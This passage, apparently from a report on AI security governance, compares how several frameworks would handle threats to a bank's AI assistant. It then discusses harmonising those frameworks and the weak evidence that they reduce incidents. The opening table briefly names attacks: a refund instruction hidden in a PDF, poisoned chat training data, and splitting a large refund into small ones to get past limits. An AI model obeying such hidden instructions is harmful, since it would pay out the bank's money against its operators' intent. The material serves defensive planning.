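| Poisoned customer chats | Repeat data checks when revising the model | Clean training data | Check data quality | Caught, with overlap |
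| Refund instruction hidden in a PDF | Limit the system's permissions | Names the attack | Nothing specific | Caught by two together |
| Nobody reads the logs | Only recommends analysing them | Describes what to look for | Yearly audit of procedures | Caught if log review is a procedure |
| Compression after testing | Unclear | Nothing specific | Requires testing, but not of a particular version | Escapes |
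| Ten small refunds that add up to a large one | Limits each permission | Covers the steps | Nothing specific | The combination escapes |
| Corrupted rankings in the original model | General rules on training data | General advice on poisoning | General rules on development | Escapes |
| Refund key still works after shutdown | Delete configuration details | Nothing on retirement | Document who is competent | Escapes |
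| Stranger claims the old model's name | Nothing specific | Nothing on retirement | Nothing specific | Escapes |

Most of these problems come from areas where the frameworks are weak, so four out of nine isn't an estimate of the share of all threats the three documents would catch.

Using more than one framework helps most with the hidden instruction, because ATLAS describes the attack and ETSI requires the limit on permissions that would contain it. It also improves log review, provided the bank makes that review a written procedure that the ISO auditor can check. Staff can then use ATLAS to learn what to look for in the logs.

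The overlaps are of limited help. All three documents call for some check on the customer chats, but the bank needs to check them only once. Repeating the check for each document's audience would add paperwork without making the chats any safer. Dhiman describes companies that end up with a separate AI inventory and risk register for each framework.

The same five problems are missing from all three documents, but other sources address four of them. ISO/IEC 27001 addresses the refund key, the 32-stage model addresses compression and abandoned names, and OWASP's principle of least agency addresses the repeated refunds. The fifth problem is the rankings, which only the original developer can protect.

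The bank would therefore have to consult six documents, and the last three would add only about four useful sentences. It would do better to write those sentences into its own checklist than to adopt three more frameworks in full.

### One list made from 52

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines 52 guidance documents into a single framework. It reduces their 7,741 recommendations to 258, covering 34 topics under five headings: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, a company would otherwise need seven or more frameworks to get similar scope.

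A company can use the list without deciding which of 52 documents to trust. Each recommendation has an "AI score", which shows where new AI guidance overlaps with what the company already does. The bank has had access controls and incident plans for decades, so it could concentrate on the parts that AI changes.

But merging documents can't cover what all the originals leave out. None of the 34 topics is named for retirement, though topics such as inventory or IT management could include recommendations on it. The topics also group work by subject, so they don't show when to do it.

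Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, deal with some of this. They connect the 258 recommendations to more than 1,200 practical resources, arrange the steps under planning, development, deployment, operation and improvement, and suggest which team should do each step. They acknowledge that their advice is still the same for every organisation and leave tailoring it to particular uses for later work. Their five stages don't include retirement.

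### Reconciling the terms

CoSAI wants "framework convergence, not proliferation". It complains that security teams spend time matching NIST's terms to ATLAS's when they could be building defences. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) also argue in *The Unified Control Framework* that fragmented guidance raises companies' costs. They work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but a rough calculation for the bank suggests the cost is real.

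ETSI's standard has 72 provisions, ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls and ATLAS had 35 mitigations in May 2026. To find every overlap, the bank would have to compare each item with every item in the other two documents:

(72 × 38) + (72 × 35) + (38 × 35) = 6,586 pairs.

At one minute per pair, that would take about 110 hours, and ATLAS changes several times a year. Assigning each item to a heading on one common list would require only 145 decisions. This is the best practical argument for a harmonised list such as CSET's, even if the bank never adopts the list's recommendations.

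Mapping one framework to another can still go wrong when both use the same word for different things. ETSI's "deployment" phase covers communication with users, while NIST's "deployment" attacks are attacks on a model already in use, such as prompt injection. A bank that matched the two would assign prompt injection to the staff who write its customer notices.

Dhiman warns that tables matching one framework's clauses to another's can also hide differences in what the documents govern. One might pair ETSI's rule on hashes with ISO's controls on suppliers because both concern downloaded models. The bank could have an excellent procedure for choosing suppliers and still install a tampered file.

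One framework for everything is probably the wrong goal. ATLAS needs frequent updates to keep up with attackers, while an auditor needs a standard that stays the same long enough to check systems against it. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, found that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify complement each other. CoSAI's more specific requests are for shared terms for threats, standard tests and agreed baselines, which would make several frameworks easier to use together without merging them.

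Even the supporters of convergence have been slow to bring their frameworks together. CoSAI has since published two more frameworks. One of the two leaders of the group behind its 2025 paper worked at Cisco, which released its own framework five months later. CoSAI did, however, build its risk map from Google's existing data.

### Does following a framework reduce incidents?

No published study appears to have compared incident rates between organisations that follow an AI security framework and similar organisations that don't. The case for every framework in the table therefore rests on argument, expert judgement and evidence about individual defences.

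*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) comes closest to using real incidents. It checked 480 of them against several legal frameworks and found that 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires after release. This doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented many of them, because the study includes only systems that had an incident, and systems that never had one might be monitored just as badly.

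The figure doesn't measure lawbreaking either, since Article 72 is for high-risk systems, whose rules don't apply yet. The study also relies on public records, so it can miss monitoring that companies don't publish. Of the 219 incidents that fell under EU data-protection law, 92.2% had too little documentation for a firm judgement.

Huang and colleagues estimated how stronger security controls would affect the feasibility of ATLAS's attack techniques. They scored controls in five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3 and used fixed rules to calculate each technique's feasibility. They then set selected controls to 3 and recalculated. An overall index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for one project (7%) and from 324 to 266 for another (18%).

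These results show how the scoring rules work rather than how attackers behave, and Huang and colleagues state that the scores don't predict how often attacks will happen. They proved that a stronger control can never make a technique more feasible under their rules, so the scores could only fall or stay the same. Their more useful finding is that the worst-case risk didn't change, because some techniques depended on controls outside the group they had strengthened. The bank could likewise improve most of its scores and remain just as exposed through the refund tool.

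Certification doesn't rule out a serious breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the software company SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations, two common forms of security assurance, the whole time its build pipeline was compromised. One case can't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches on average.

Industry figures don't settle the question either. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an IBM report in which incidents involving companies' own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of breaches in a year. Many new frameworks came out over the same period, but companies also used much more AI, and the share could have risen faster without the frameworks. The paper also reports that the proportion of organisations requiring IT approval before staff deploy AI tools fell from 45% to 38%. If companies are dropping even that basic check,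 many probably aren't following the longer frameworks closely enough for anyone to judge whether those frameworks work.
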